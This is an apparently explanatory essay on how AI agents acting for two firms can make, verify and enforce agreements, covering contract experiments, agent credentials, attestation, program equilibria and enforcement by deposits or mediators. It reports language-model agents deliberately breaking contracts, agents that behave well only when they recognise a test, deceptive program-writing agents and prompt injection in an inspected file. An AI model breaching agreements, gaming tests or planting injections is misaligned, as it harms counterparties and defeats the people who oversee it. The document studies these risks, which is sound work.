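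Each party can also change a commitment in defined ways. The creditor can release the debtor, as the forecaster might if a storm turned out to sea, or assign the benefit to someone else, such as a sister company. The debtor can delegate the duty or cancel the commitment, though the agreement may set a penalty for cancelling. When the studio replaces its agent, it can look up every open commitment and give the list to the new agent.

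This representation depends only on what the parties did. An outsider can compare a request at 14:00 with the machines available at 15:00, but can't check whether the studio's agent sincerely meant to lend. The drawback is that somebody has to decide in advance what counts as a storm warning.

### Why the terms stay incomplete

No list of commitments can cover everything. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield draw on an old finding in economics that real contracts always have gaps. The parties can't foresee every situation, writing down even the foreseeable ones takes time, and some terms are useless because nobody could verify whether they were kept. The instructions people give to AI systems have gaps for similar reasons.

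Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker who has to carry boxes across a room and finds a vase in the way. A human employee walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and social norms supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. Two agents bargaining over machine time are in a position similar to the robot's if they have no shared norms to fill the gaps in their agreement, although language models have at least been trained on a great deal of text about human norms.

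*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of gap in contracts. A contract can be underspecified, which leaves several ways to comply. The draft above doesn't specify which hundred machines the studio has to free, so the studio could offer its slowest. A contract can also become impossible to satisfy in a situation that nobody anticipated. If a hurricane destroys the studio's power line, the studio can't supply the machines, and the agents have to decide for themselves what should happen.

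Agents can add contingency clauses, which set out what happens if something goes wrong, or agree on a procedure for filling gaps in the agreement later. The procedure is easier to write, but it works only if both agents are still willing to talk when their interests diverge.

### Words or code: the CT-Bench experiment

In July 2026, Wyse and colleagues used CT-Bench, a board game for two agents, to test whether agents handle terms better when they are written in code or in ordinary language. The choice matters if written terms always have gaps.

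The board has four rows of four squares. Both players, Red and Blue, start in the top left corner and try to reach the bottom right. Most squares are red or blue, and a player uses up a chip of the matching colour to enter one. Red has 14 red chips and Blue has 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and a player that doesn't reach it scores nothing.

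In the main version, the players can't swap chips directly. Instead, each can promise to spend chips on some of the other's later moves, but nothing forces it to keep the promise. A player that breaks its promise saves 5 points per chip, but its partner may be stranded and lose everything.

Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards of three types. On the 20 independent boards, each player could reach the goal alone. On the 20 mutually dependent boards, each player needed exactly two chips from the other. On the 40 asymmetric boards, Red could finish alone but Blue needed help. GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models each played against copies of themselves.

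Without contracts, players failed to honour 32 per cent of promised payments on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. Haiku failed on only 1 per cent and the smaller Qwen model on 94 per cent.

The players could then negotiate a contract before the first move, for up to eight turns. There were three forms:

- **Coded squares.** A separate model, the judge, turned the agreed terms into a list of squares, each with the player who would pay, the player who would benefit and the colour of the chip. Both players had to accept the list. Software then made the payments, and a player that couldn't pay scored zero for the game.
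- **Natural language.** The judge kept the whole negotiation as the contract. At every turn it reread the conversation and decided whether the proposed move was covered. If so, the payment went through automatically.
- **Coded points.** Each player could promise to give the other up to 20 of its own points if it reached the goal itself, and software transferred them at the end. This is a side payment, a transfer agreed in advance that depends on what the parties do.

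On the mutually dependent boards, both players reached the goal less often with a contract in natural language (46 per cent of games) than with no contract (61 per cent). With a contract that used coded squares, both reached it in 79 per cent of games.

Natural-language and coded contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, out of the four the players needed between them. The players had to arrange the rest with ordinary promises during the game. Those with coded contracts proposed 3.0 such arrangements per game and agreed on 1.4, while those with natural-language contracts proposed 1.4 and agreed on 0.7. When players with natural-language contracts declined to trade, they cited the contract as the reason 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for players with coded contracts. They apparently treated an incomplete agreement as if it were complete.

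Wyse and colleagues attribute the difference to how the contract represents the terms. But the players with coded terms also saw a short summary and had to confirm it, while the others had only their conversation. A short summary in plain English that listed what remained open and was signed by both sides might have worked as well as code, but the experiment didn't include one.

#### Who gained

On the asymmetric boards, the weaker player, Blue, gained most. With coded squares, Blue's average score was 68 per cent higher than without a contract, while Red's didn't change significantly. In 49 per cent of these contracts, each player paid for the same number of squares, even though Red didn't need any help.

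Bargaining theory would predict a different outcome. Suppose Red can take its shortest route without help and Blue needs one red chip. Without a deal, Red scores 70 and Blue scores 0. If Red gives up the chip, Red scores 65 and Blue scores 75, so cooperation raises their combined score by 70 points. With equal weights, Nash's rule splits that gain equally, leaving Red with 105 and Blue with 35. Blue would have to give Red 40 points for the chip. The points contracts allowed at most 20, but even that would raise Red's score from 70 to 85.

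The models drove harder bargains when they negotiated over points. On 39 per cent of the asymmetric boards, only one player got any points from the other. Red did best with take-it-or-leave-it offers, which earned it an average of 7.4 points. The form of a contract can therefore affect who benefits, perhaps because points are easy to compare, while the value of a paid square depends on the route it opens.

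Models agreed to contracts 86 per cent of the time. Haiku, which almost never broke a promise, agreed least often, at 67 per cent.

#### Limits of the experiment

Each model played only against itself, so CT-Bench doesn't show what happens when two models read the same clause differently. Each game was also a single encounter, so players couldn't build or lose trust from one game to the next. Every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each form of contract. None of the six models was among the strongest available in mid-2026.

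More importantly for treaty-like agreements, software enforced all three forms of contract, whereas the forecaster and the studio would have to carry out most of their terms themselves.

### Text and code in one document

Ian Grigg, a financial cryptographer, devised the Ricardian contract in the 1990s as a single document that people can read as legal text and programs can read as data. The issuer signs it digitally, and a short cryptographic fingerprint computed from the text identifies it. Later transactions can cite that fingerprint, so neither side can quietly substitute a different version.

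This would suit the lending agreement, since both firms' lawyers could read the document that the agents use. But the text and code can still conflict. If the text requires "prompt" help and the code waits six hours, the parties need a rule about which prevails.

In June 2026, ClawBank and Shodai announced a logo contract that was supposedly of this kind. The companies themselves claim it was the first between AI agents. A single logo is little evidence that such a document would still work after two years of storms and deadlines.

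### Terms that nobody enforces

Sajja and colleagues built a test called ContractSim, in which no one enforces the agreement. A customer and a caterer use ordinary language to agree on regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup, and then each decides week by week whether to do what it promised. The contract runs for 11 weeks that alternate between payment and delivery, beginning and ending with a payment. Ingredient prices can change, food can spoil and some of the caterer's orders can arrive short, but only the caterer sees when these things happen.

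The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash or GPT-5.6 Sol. Sajja and colleagues tested all nine pairings three times in each of six environments. The agents reached agreement in 159 of the 162 negotiations.

#### Negotiating under uncertainty

The agents' contracts were close to the best available when outcomes involved no chance, but much worse when outcomes had large random swings. In one environment with such swings, only three of the nine pairings reached contracts that on average left both sides better off than no deal. Across all environments, about 15 per cent of contracts made at least one side worse off. The agents also often rejected a better proposal than the one they eventually signed.

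A simple rule did better. The agent starts with an ambitious target, lowers it towards its limit as the deadline approaches, and accepts the other side's last offer once that offer meets the target. If the studio's agent lowered its target for the machine time linearly from $1,000 to a limit of $910, it would accept $955 halfway through the talks. When both negotiators followed this kind of rule and kept their private information to themselves, they found mutually beneficial contracts even in the environments with the largest swings.

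The agents never wrote contingency clauses unless told to, although being able to write such clauses is the main advantage of ordinary language over a fixed form. They could, for example, have let the caterer deliver missing dishes the following week or replace a pizza with two portions of pasta. When Sajja and colleagues told the agents to include contingency clauses, they did, but the contracts became hardly any easier to fulfil, apparently because the agents didn't know which clauses they needed.

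#### Keeping the contract

To test separately whether the models carry out contracts, Sajja and colleagues gave them 180 prepared contracts and paired them with a program that complied as long as they did. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90 per cent of games, usually by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. As the caterer, Opus 5 broke it in 42 per cent of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29 per cent and Gemini in 16 per cent. A program that always tried to comply failed to do so in about 3 per cent of games because of bad luck.

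Breaking the contract was slightly more profitable than complying with it. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol ended with money and food worth $366 on average, compared with $344 for the compliant program. As a caterer, Opus 5 made a profit of $54, compared with $49.

The models broke contracts about as often when a well-run caterer had a 95 per cent chance of fulfilling them as when it had a 55 per cent chance, so difficult terms don't explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning classed 94 per cent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56 per cent of the caterers'. In one game, an Opus 5 caterer delivered faithfully until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, and then stopped. As Telser's theory predicts, it kept the agreement only while continuing was worth more than stopping.

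The models had instructions to maximise their own gains in a one-off encounter, so these results don't mean that they would cheat a long-standing partner. When Sajja and colleagues told the agents not to breach first, or that they would deal with each other again, the breach rate fell to between 3 and 13 per cent. With both additions, customers mostly did about as well as the compliant program, but caterers did considerably worse. A principal that benefits from its agent's breaches therefore has a reason to leave out such instructions, and the counterparty normally can't see whether they are there.

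This is another reason for the two clusters to exchange favours in small steps. If the studio paid for a whole season of machine time at the end, its agent, like the customer who has already eaten, would have to choose whether to pay for something it had already received. Even with small steps someone has to move last, so the final step should be worth less than the chance to deal again.

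## How each side checks the other

Before the forecaster's agent sends a hurricane simulation to the studio, it tries to determine whether it is dealing with the same agent as last month, whether that agent kept the terms, and whether it will keep them next time. Each question needs its own evidence, because an agent that cheats can still prove its identity, and one that has always kept the terms may be waiting to cheat until it has more to gain.

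### Is it the same counterparty?

Agents can identify themselves with digital signatures. The studio's agent holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. It signs each message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the holder of the private key. A certificate authority, an organisation both sides trust, issues a signed credential stating that the public key belongs to the studio.

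A credential proves that the sender controls the studio's key, but the sender may have a different model, memory or instructions from last month, since the studio can give the key to any successor. The forecaster needs to know about such changes because they affect how likely the agent is to remember a breach and respond to it.

Larsson (2026), in *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)*, proposes a broader credential, a signed file called a manifest that lists an agent's role, supervisor, permitted tools, spending limits and an expiry date. The agent's name can end in a generation number, which goes up when a successor replaces the agent and inherits its notes. If the studio's agent changed from generation 3 to generation 4 overnight, the forecaster could go back to small loans until it had tested the new agent.

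The generation number wouldn't show every change, however. The sample manifest names a small Claude model as the agent's first choice and a Gemini model as its fallback, so a single generation can run on models from two companies. The manifest also gives the agent a performance score of 0.94, but the agent's own organisation issues this manifest, so the signature proves only that the organisation claims this score.

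AITLP is far from a standard. Larsson submitted it as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. No working group had adopted the April 2026 version, which was set to expire on 5 October 2026. Larsson's company, Agentflow, makes a platform that the draft cites as an example.

The draft is meant to complement three other protocols. A2A carries messages between agents, MCP connects agents to tools, and ANS is a proposed directory for finding agents. A2A and MCP are in commercial use. Google launched A2A and Anthropic launched MCP, and both have since handed them to the Linux Foundation or a fund under it. According to Larsson, none of the three governs how an organisation creates, supervises and retires its agents.

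### Did it do what it promised?

The studio could log every request and every machine it freed, but the forecaster would want to know that nobody had edited the log afterwards. A tamper-evident log reveals such edits with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes its hash. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering the record for March changes every later hash.

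The studio could still rewrite its log for March and recompute the hashes that follow. To make this detectable, it sends the latest hash to the forecaster every day. If the studio rewrites an earlier entry, its log no longer matches the hashes the forecaster has kept.

The log then proves what the studio recorded at the time, but not that the record was true or complete. If the studio's agent frees 60 machines and records 100, the log will still show 100. It is therefore better for both agents to sign each step, with the forecaster's agent signing the request and then a receipt for the machines that responded.

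Disputes over whether a message arrived are harder to settle. If the forecaster says it requested machines at 14:00 and the studio says no request arrived, a signed request shows only that the forecaster wrote one. The agents could post requests to a timestamped log that both can read and neither controls, and agree that a request counts as received once it appears there. The log's operator acts as a witness and needs no power to enforce anything.

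Some breaches, such as secretly copying the forecaster's data, leave nothing for the victim to see. Larsson's draft requires the system to block and log any attempt to use a forbidden tool, but the system reports the attempt to the agent's own supervisor. The forecaster would learn of it only if the agreement required the studio to share such reports.

Audits can deter hidden breaches without covering every transaction. Suppose that copying the data is worth 1 unit to the studio, that an audit always detects it, and that detection ends the lending for good. With a continuation probability of 0.9, the studio would lose future lending worth 9 units, so auditing one loan in nine at random is enough. With a continuation probability of 0.6, it would lose only 1.5 units, and the forecaster would have to audit two loans in three.

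### Which software is running?

An audit of the studio's logs is only as reliable as the software that writes them. Hardware attestation is a chip's signed statement of which software is running, and it works as follows:

1. As the server starts, a security chip records a hash of each piece of software before it runs.
2. The forecaster's agent sends the server a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs this number together with the hashes, using a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
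4. The forecaster's agent checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software that both sides agreed on.

The random number stops the studio from replaying an old statement after changing the software. Remote attestation is more mature than agent credentials. The IETF published a general architecture for it in 2023, and the main makers of server processors sell chips that support it.

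Attestation shows which software the chip measured, but not whether that software will behave well. It also doesn't cover anything left out of the hashes. An agent's conduct depends on its model's weights, its instructions and its memory, so hashing only the program that runs the model would let the studio rewrite the instructions undetected. A hash of the instructions would show the forecaster that they had changed without revealing their contents, and Larsson's manifest has a field for one. Memory is harder to cover because it changes with every interaction.

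The studio also owns the servers, so it could tamper with them. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to Intel and AMD servers defeated these protections using equipment that cost less than about $1,000. The studio is unlikely to do this to save a night of rendering, but the risk matters more when the stakes are high.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
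| Signed credential | The sender controls the studio's key | Whether the model, memory or instructions have changed |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has altered the entries since the forecaster received the hash | Whether the entries were true and complete |
| Hardware attestation | The chip measured this exact software | What the software will do, and anything the hashes omit |

### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

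If the forecaster can verify which software makes the lending decisions, it may be able to work out from the code what that software will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls the study of such situations open-source game theory. The field also covers institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws.

Suppose the two firms deal for a single month, with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both lend, 1 each if neither lends, and 0 for the lender and 3 for the borrower if only one lends). Each firm submits a program that reads the other firm's program and then decides, on the firm's behalf, whether to lend. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither firm gains by submitting a different one.

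In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) used the fact that programs can read each other's code. Each firm submits a program that lends its machines if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise keeps them. Two copies lend to each other, and each firm gets 2. If the studio submits anything else, the forecaster's program keeps its machines, and the studio gets at most 1. Neither firm gains by switching, so the two programs cooperate in a single round, where promises alone would change nothing.

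However, one extra space in the studio's file would make both programs refuse to lend, even though the programs still did the same thing. The firms would have to agree on every character in advance, and if one of them made even a small correction, the cooperation would end.

### Programs that look for a proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

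When FairBot meets a copy of itself, a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that each program can prove the other will cooperate. This seems circular because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove.

Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P had a proof, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The logical system can prove this conditional, "if P is provable, then P", from FairBot's code. Löb's theorem states that any such system that can prove this conditional can also prove P. Both programs therefore find a proof of P and cooperate.

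Löb's own proof uses a self-referential sentence S, "if S is provable, then P". If S is provable, the system can prove both S and the fact that S is provable. Together these yield P, so P is provable too. We already know that P is true if it is provable, so P is true if S is provable. This conditional is S itself, so the system has proved S. S is therefore provable, and P follows.

FairBot, as described, can search forever for a proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, examines versions that stop at a fixed limit. Two such agents cooperate if the limit is high enough, but defect if it is too low to complete any proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, verifies this result with proof-checking software.

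FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, so extra spaces in the code don't prevent cooperation. It is also safe from exploitation, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the other side will, and a sound logical system proves only true statements.

Under a more generous rule, a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Duclaux and colleagues show that, surprisingly, two such programs defect against each other. Löb's theorem now applies to defection, so each program finds a proof that the other will defect.

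When the generous program meets a FairBot with the same search limit, FairBot defects and the generous program cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues settled this previously open problem with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in one program's code produces the other program, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

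### Programs that simulate each other

A program can also run the other program and copy what it does. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solved this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result.

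When two copies meet, each simulation has probability ε of cooperating outright, which ends the chain. With ε at 0.1, the chain averages ten programs. It always ends in cooperation, and each earlier program copies that move, so both firms lend and each gets 2.

If the studio submits a program that never lends, Oesterheld's program lends only in the one case in ten where it doesn't simulate. The studio then earns

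0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2,

which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. For other values of ε, a constant defector earns 1 + 2ε, so cheating doesn't pay as long as ε is below 1/2. This matches the earlier result for repeated dealings, with 1 − ε in place of δ. In effect, the program plays out a repeated relationship in simulation before making its single real move.

The table gives the other firm's payoff for each of three programs it could submit. PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, is a variant of FairBot that defects against programs that always cooperate.

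| Program | Other firm submits the same program | Other firm always lends | Other firm never lends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Oesterheld's program, ε = 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |

Two firms that choose different designs can still cooperate. Oesterheld's later *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that his program and a proof-based FairBot form a cooperative equilibrium.

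The basic simulation method can fail when there are more than two parties. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a program with two counterparties would have to simulate both. With ε at 0.1, each simulation would start 1.8 new ones on average, and the total could grow without end. An agreement between two agents doesn't have this problem.

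### Can language models read each other's strategies?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict what a program will do. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84 per cent when they had replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. The models were less accurate on programs that use randomness.

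All of these models are now out of date, so current ones would probably do better. But the question was also easier than the forecaster's, which is how a program would treat the forecaster in particular, including in situations that the program's author may have designed to mislead.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code while playing ten rounds of a game. The models then saw the code and the scores and wrote new programs, for ten generations in all. Some models were told simply to maximise their score. Others were told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group was told it could use deception wherever it helped.

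The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents, and every type scored best against the cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated what would happen if the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of only deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain score-maximisers took over.

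The programs read their opponents' code most in the first generation and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models settled on simple programs similar to tit-for-tat, which need only the opponent's past moves. Because the game lasted ten rounds, programs could reward and punish each other without reading code, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether reading code can produce cooperation in a one-round game.

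Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, studied single encounters between strategies written in ordinary language instead of code. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or keeps them all. Each player's strategy is a short document, and the dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's document. As referee, Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and worked out what the dictator's strategy required. Glass entered nine strategies, and each acted as dictator towards every strategy, including itself.

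The best strategy, sharing with exactly those who would share in return, scored 59.1. Always sharing came eighth with 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeated the refereeing and agreed with Opus on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively.

The winning strategy has the same circularity as FairBot. If two players each share only when the other would, the rule is satisfied whether both share or both take. The referee settled this by choosing to share, on the grounds that reciprocal strategies are cooperative in spirit. This is a sensible reading, but the result depends on the referee's judgement, whereas Löb's theorem guarantees it for FairBot.

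Some well-meaning strategies failed to cooperate even though they could read each other. One refused to share with players who were generous to cheats, and another refused to share with players who would take from someone who always shares. Each treated the other as an offender, so they took from each other. Two lending agents could clash in the same way if they disagreed about how to treat a third firm.

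Cooperation in this game also required little sacrifice relative to its benefit. Glass assumed that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so the recipient gained about five times what the dictator lost by sharing. With lending, the borrower gains only twice what the lender loses. Glass calculated that cooperative strategies would still prevail at that ratio, provided the referee's decisions stayed the same.

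### How much has to be visible?

Full access to a counterparty's code is unlikely in practice, so Duclaux and colleagues studied partial transparency, using eight formal programs instead of language models. Each program received only probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. It cooperated if the programs it would cooperate with had a combined probability above a set caution threshold. Transparency ranged from 0, where the probabilities gave no information about the opponent, to 1, where they identified it exactly.

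Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and clues about the programs' behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it as the more successful programs spread. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for cooperation. Clues about the similarity of the programs' code lowered the threshold further, to 0.07. Only programs that required complete certainty needed full transparency.

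The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an unproven assumption about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The result is encouraging for the lending firms because it suggests that an agent may not need to see everything. Duclaux and colleagues regard it as a warning because they worry about agents colluding when they are supposed to check each other.

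### What inspection can't settle

Nobody can read a large language model's weights the way they can read a short program, and Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible. Even for ordinary code, no general method can work out what every possible program will do. Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which programs of any kind could read their opponents' code, but the top three ignored that code and played at random.

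One way around this is to take the decision away from the model. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has language models write their strategies as readable code. The studio's agent could likewise write a one-page program that decides when to free machines, and the forecaster could read it. The model would still negotiate and handle unusual cases, but it couldn't withhold machines at its own discretion.

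This helps only if the program the forecaster reads is the one in control. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can change what its program does without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, in which neither side reads the other's program. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Attestation can show that the code on the server matches the code on display, but the studio's staff could still disconnect the machines.

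Testing the other agent has a similar weakness. An agent can behave well when it recognises a test and cheat the rest of the time. The draft lending agreement has this problem because it defines a breach by how many machines answer a test signal. If the studio can tell test signals from real requests, it could free its machines only for the tests. The forecaster should therefore make its tests look exactly like ordinary jobs.

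Inspection also reveals secrets. In the earlier bargaining example, an even split gave a price of $955. If the forecaster's agent could read the studio's limit of $910, it could offer $911 and refuse to go higher. An agent that can read a program can also see how to exploit it. If the studio's program forgives one missed loan every quarter, the forecaster can skip exactly one loan every quarter.

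The inspecting agent also takes a risk, because the studio's file could contain a prompt injection that makes the agent report no problems. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, some of the deceptive agents wrote code that seemed meant mainly to mislead the opponent.

Inspection in a sealed environment would protect some secrets. The forecaster could send a copy of its agent to an attested server that neither firm controls. There, the copy would read the studio's program, answer one agreed yes-or-no question, and be erased. But the firms would have to limit the number of questions, because seven answers are enough to find a price limit between $910 and $1,000 to the nearest dollar.

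## What makes the terms hold

Inspection may reveal a breach, but it won't deter the studio unless the studio then loses more than the 1 unit it gains by keeping its machines. The forecaster can cause that loss on its own by refusing to lend again. Every other method relies on someone or something else, such as another firm, a person who holds money, or software that controls the machines, any of which can fail or cheat.

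### Ending cooperation

The forecaster's agent can stop lending without asking anyone, and it has to trust only its own judgement that a breach took place. But the forecaster also loses the use of the studio's machines, which leaves it 1 unit worse off for each month of suspension. After the breach, the studio's agent can therefore offer to resume lending at once, which would leave both firms better off than a two-month suspension. If the forecaster's agent always accepts such offers, its threat to suspend lending is not credible.

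The threat also fails if δ is below 1/2, or if one breach is worth much more than an ordinary month of lending. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied how agents use such moments in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. In Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe and can make deals before each turn. The agents were neural networks but not language models. They learned first from records of human games and then by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). Two agents could agree to leave each other alone for the next turn, or agree on exactly which moves each would make.

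When software enforced the agents' deals, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as those that couldn't. When agents could break their deals, one that expected its partners to keep their word, and chose its own best move even if that broke the deal, won two or three times as often as agents that never broke a deal.

Kramár and colleagues tried two responses to cheating. Some agents refused to negotiate with the cheat for the rest of the game, which greatly reduced its advantage but didn't always remove it. Others chose moves that would lower the cheat's chance of winning and raise their own, giving both goals equal weight. When these punishing agents were in the majority, they won more often than the cheats.

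The researchers also tuned a cheating agent to do as well as possible against six punishing agents. It waited until it had a lot to gain and the others were too weak to retaliate. When deals specified exact moves, it kept 99.7 per cent of them and won only 1 per cent more often than the others. In the games where it cheated, it first did so at turn 93 on average, and those games averaged 110 turns. The studio could time a breach in the same way, for instance by waiting until it had bought enough machines to no longer need the forecaster's.

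Punishing a cheat also hurt the punisher, so agents had some reason to stop punishing, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishing agents was nearly but not fully stable. Two firms lending machines also have fewer options than seven players in a board game. The forecaster can do little to the studio beyond withdrawing its own machines, unless it can involve others.

### Telling others

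One way to involve others is to warn the studio's other partners. With δ at 0.43, as in the earlier example, losing the forecaster costs the studio only 0.76 units. Suppose the studio has the same arrangement with another firm, which might also stop lending if it heard of the breach. Losing both partners would cost 1.52 units. A 32 per cent chance that the other firm hears of the breach and stops lending is enough to make the breach unprofitable.

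Sending a message takes almost no effort, so a false accusation is as easy to make as a true one. The other firm has to trust the forecaster's account, or at least a log that both sides signed. It also has a reason to ignore the warning, since it would lose 1 unit a month by breaking with a studio that has never cheated it. Warnings are also useless against an agent that can return under a new name.

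### Side payments

Under a side payment, an agent that defects has to compensate the other side. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, give an example whose payoffs are those of the lending game minus 3 in every cell. In their contract, a defector pays the other side 1.5 units. If the studio defects while the forecaster lends, the studio is left with 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the forecaster gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel. The lending game then looks like this:

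| | Studio cooperates | Studio defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecaster cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Forecaster defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the studio does, the forecaster now gets half a unit more by cooperating (2 instead of 1.5 if the studio cooperates, 1.5 instead of 1 if it defects), so cooperation dominates even in a single round. As with any penalty in this game, a payment above 1 unit is enough to make cooperation the better choice. Both agents would also want to sign, since they can expect 2 units each with the contract and 1 each without it.

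Nobody has to put money aside, and nobody pays anything while both sides keep the terms. But both agents have to trust whoever decides whether a breach took place and moves the money. If the studio can refuse to pay, its promise to compensate is no more reliable than its promise to lend.

Christoffersen and colleagues also prove a broader result for games in which one agent may propose any contract of this kind, including a payment for signing, and the others can only accept or refuse. If everyone can observe the whole game, every equilibrium that doesn't rest on empty threats produces the highest possible total reward.

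When only one agent can propose a contract, it has to leave the others only as well off as they would be without one. It keeps the rest of what the contract adds, so it wants the total payoff to be as large as possible. The result is efficient but hardly fair. In the lending game, the forecaster's agent could demand almost 1 unit from the studio for signing, which would leave the forecaster with nearly 3 units and the studio with barely more than the 1 it gets anyway. If several agents can make proposals, efficiency is no longer guaranteed.

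Agents trained by reinforcement learning could find such contracts in practice. In Cleanup, one of the paper's five games, agents collect apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean, but cleaning the river earns nothing. Selfish agents leave the cleaning to others. With contracts, they could agree on a payment for each piece of rubbish removed.

Ordinary training reached the best total reward in the prisoner's dilemma but did poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because the agents had to choose contracts before they had learned how to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore spent most of the training on randomly drawn contracts before letting the agents learn which ones to propose. In the three more complex games, agents trained this way nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained to run the whole group.

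### Deposits

A deposit deals with an agent that might refuse to pay, because the agent hands over the money before it has any reason to cheat. Suppose a breach gains the studio 1 unit, and the forecaster can detect and prove 40 per cent of breaches. If the studio then loses a deposit of D units, cheating costs it 0.4 × D on average. To deter a breach, the firms need

0.4 × D ≥ 1, or D ≥ 2.5.

The same deposit deters a studio that plans to cheat every month until somebody catches it. Such a studio would breach the terms 1/0.4 = 2.5 times on average, including the breach that is detected, and would gain 2.5 units before losing the deposit. If detection also ends the lending, the deposit can be smaller. With δ at 0.43, the studio would lose future loans worth 0.76 units, so a deposit of 1.74 units would be enough.

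The required deposit rises quickly when a breach is hard to notice. If the forecaster would discover only one in twenty secret copies of its data, deterring a breach worth 1 unit would require a deposit of 20 units. An unusually large gain from a breach also raises the required deposit. If a studio could gain 30 units by selling its machines to someone else during a hurricane, the deposit would have to be 75 units at the original detection rate.

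In an ordinary month, tying up 2.5 units at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year costs the studio about 0.02 units, far less than the 1 unit it gains from the agreement.

Both firms have to trust the holder of the deposit not to keep it, and trust whoever decides when the studio has forfeited it. A smart contract can hold the money safely if its code is sound, but it can't determine whether a cluster in another city was late because of a power cut.

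Who receives a lost deposit also matters. If it goes to the forecaster, the forecaster can profit from false accusations. A false claim for 2.5 units that succeeds two times in five is worth 1 unit on average, as much as the breach the deposit is meant to deter. Sending the money to a charity removes this temptation but leaves a real victim without compensation.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that agents can let decide for them, following a published rule. For the two clusters, the mediator might lend both firms' machines if both firms delegate to it. If only one firm delegates, the mediator would not lend that firm's machines. The table gives the forecaster's payoffs.

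| | Studio delegates | Studio defects | Studio cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecaster delegates** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Forecaster defects** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Forecaster cooperates** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and delegating is better if the studio delegates too. The rule works much like Tennenholtz's exact-copy program, except that neither firm has to read the other's code. The rule also doesn't require anyone to detect a breach or collect a payment.

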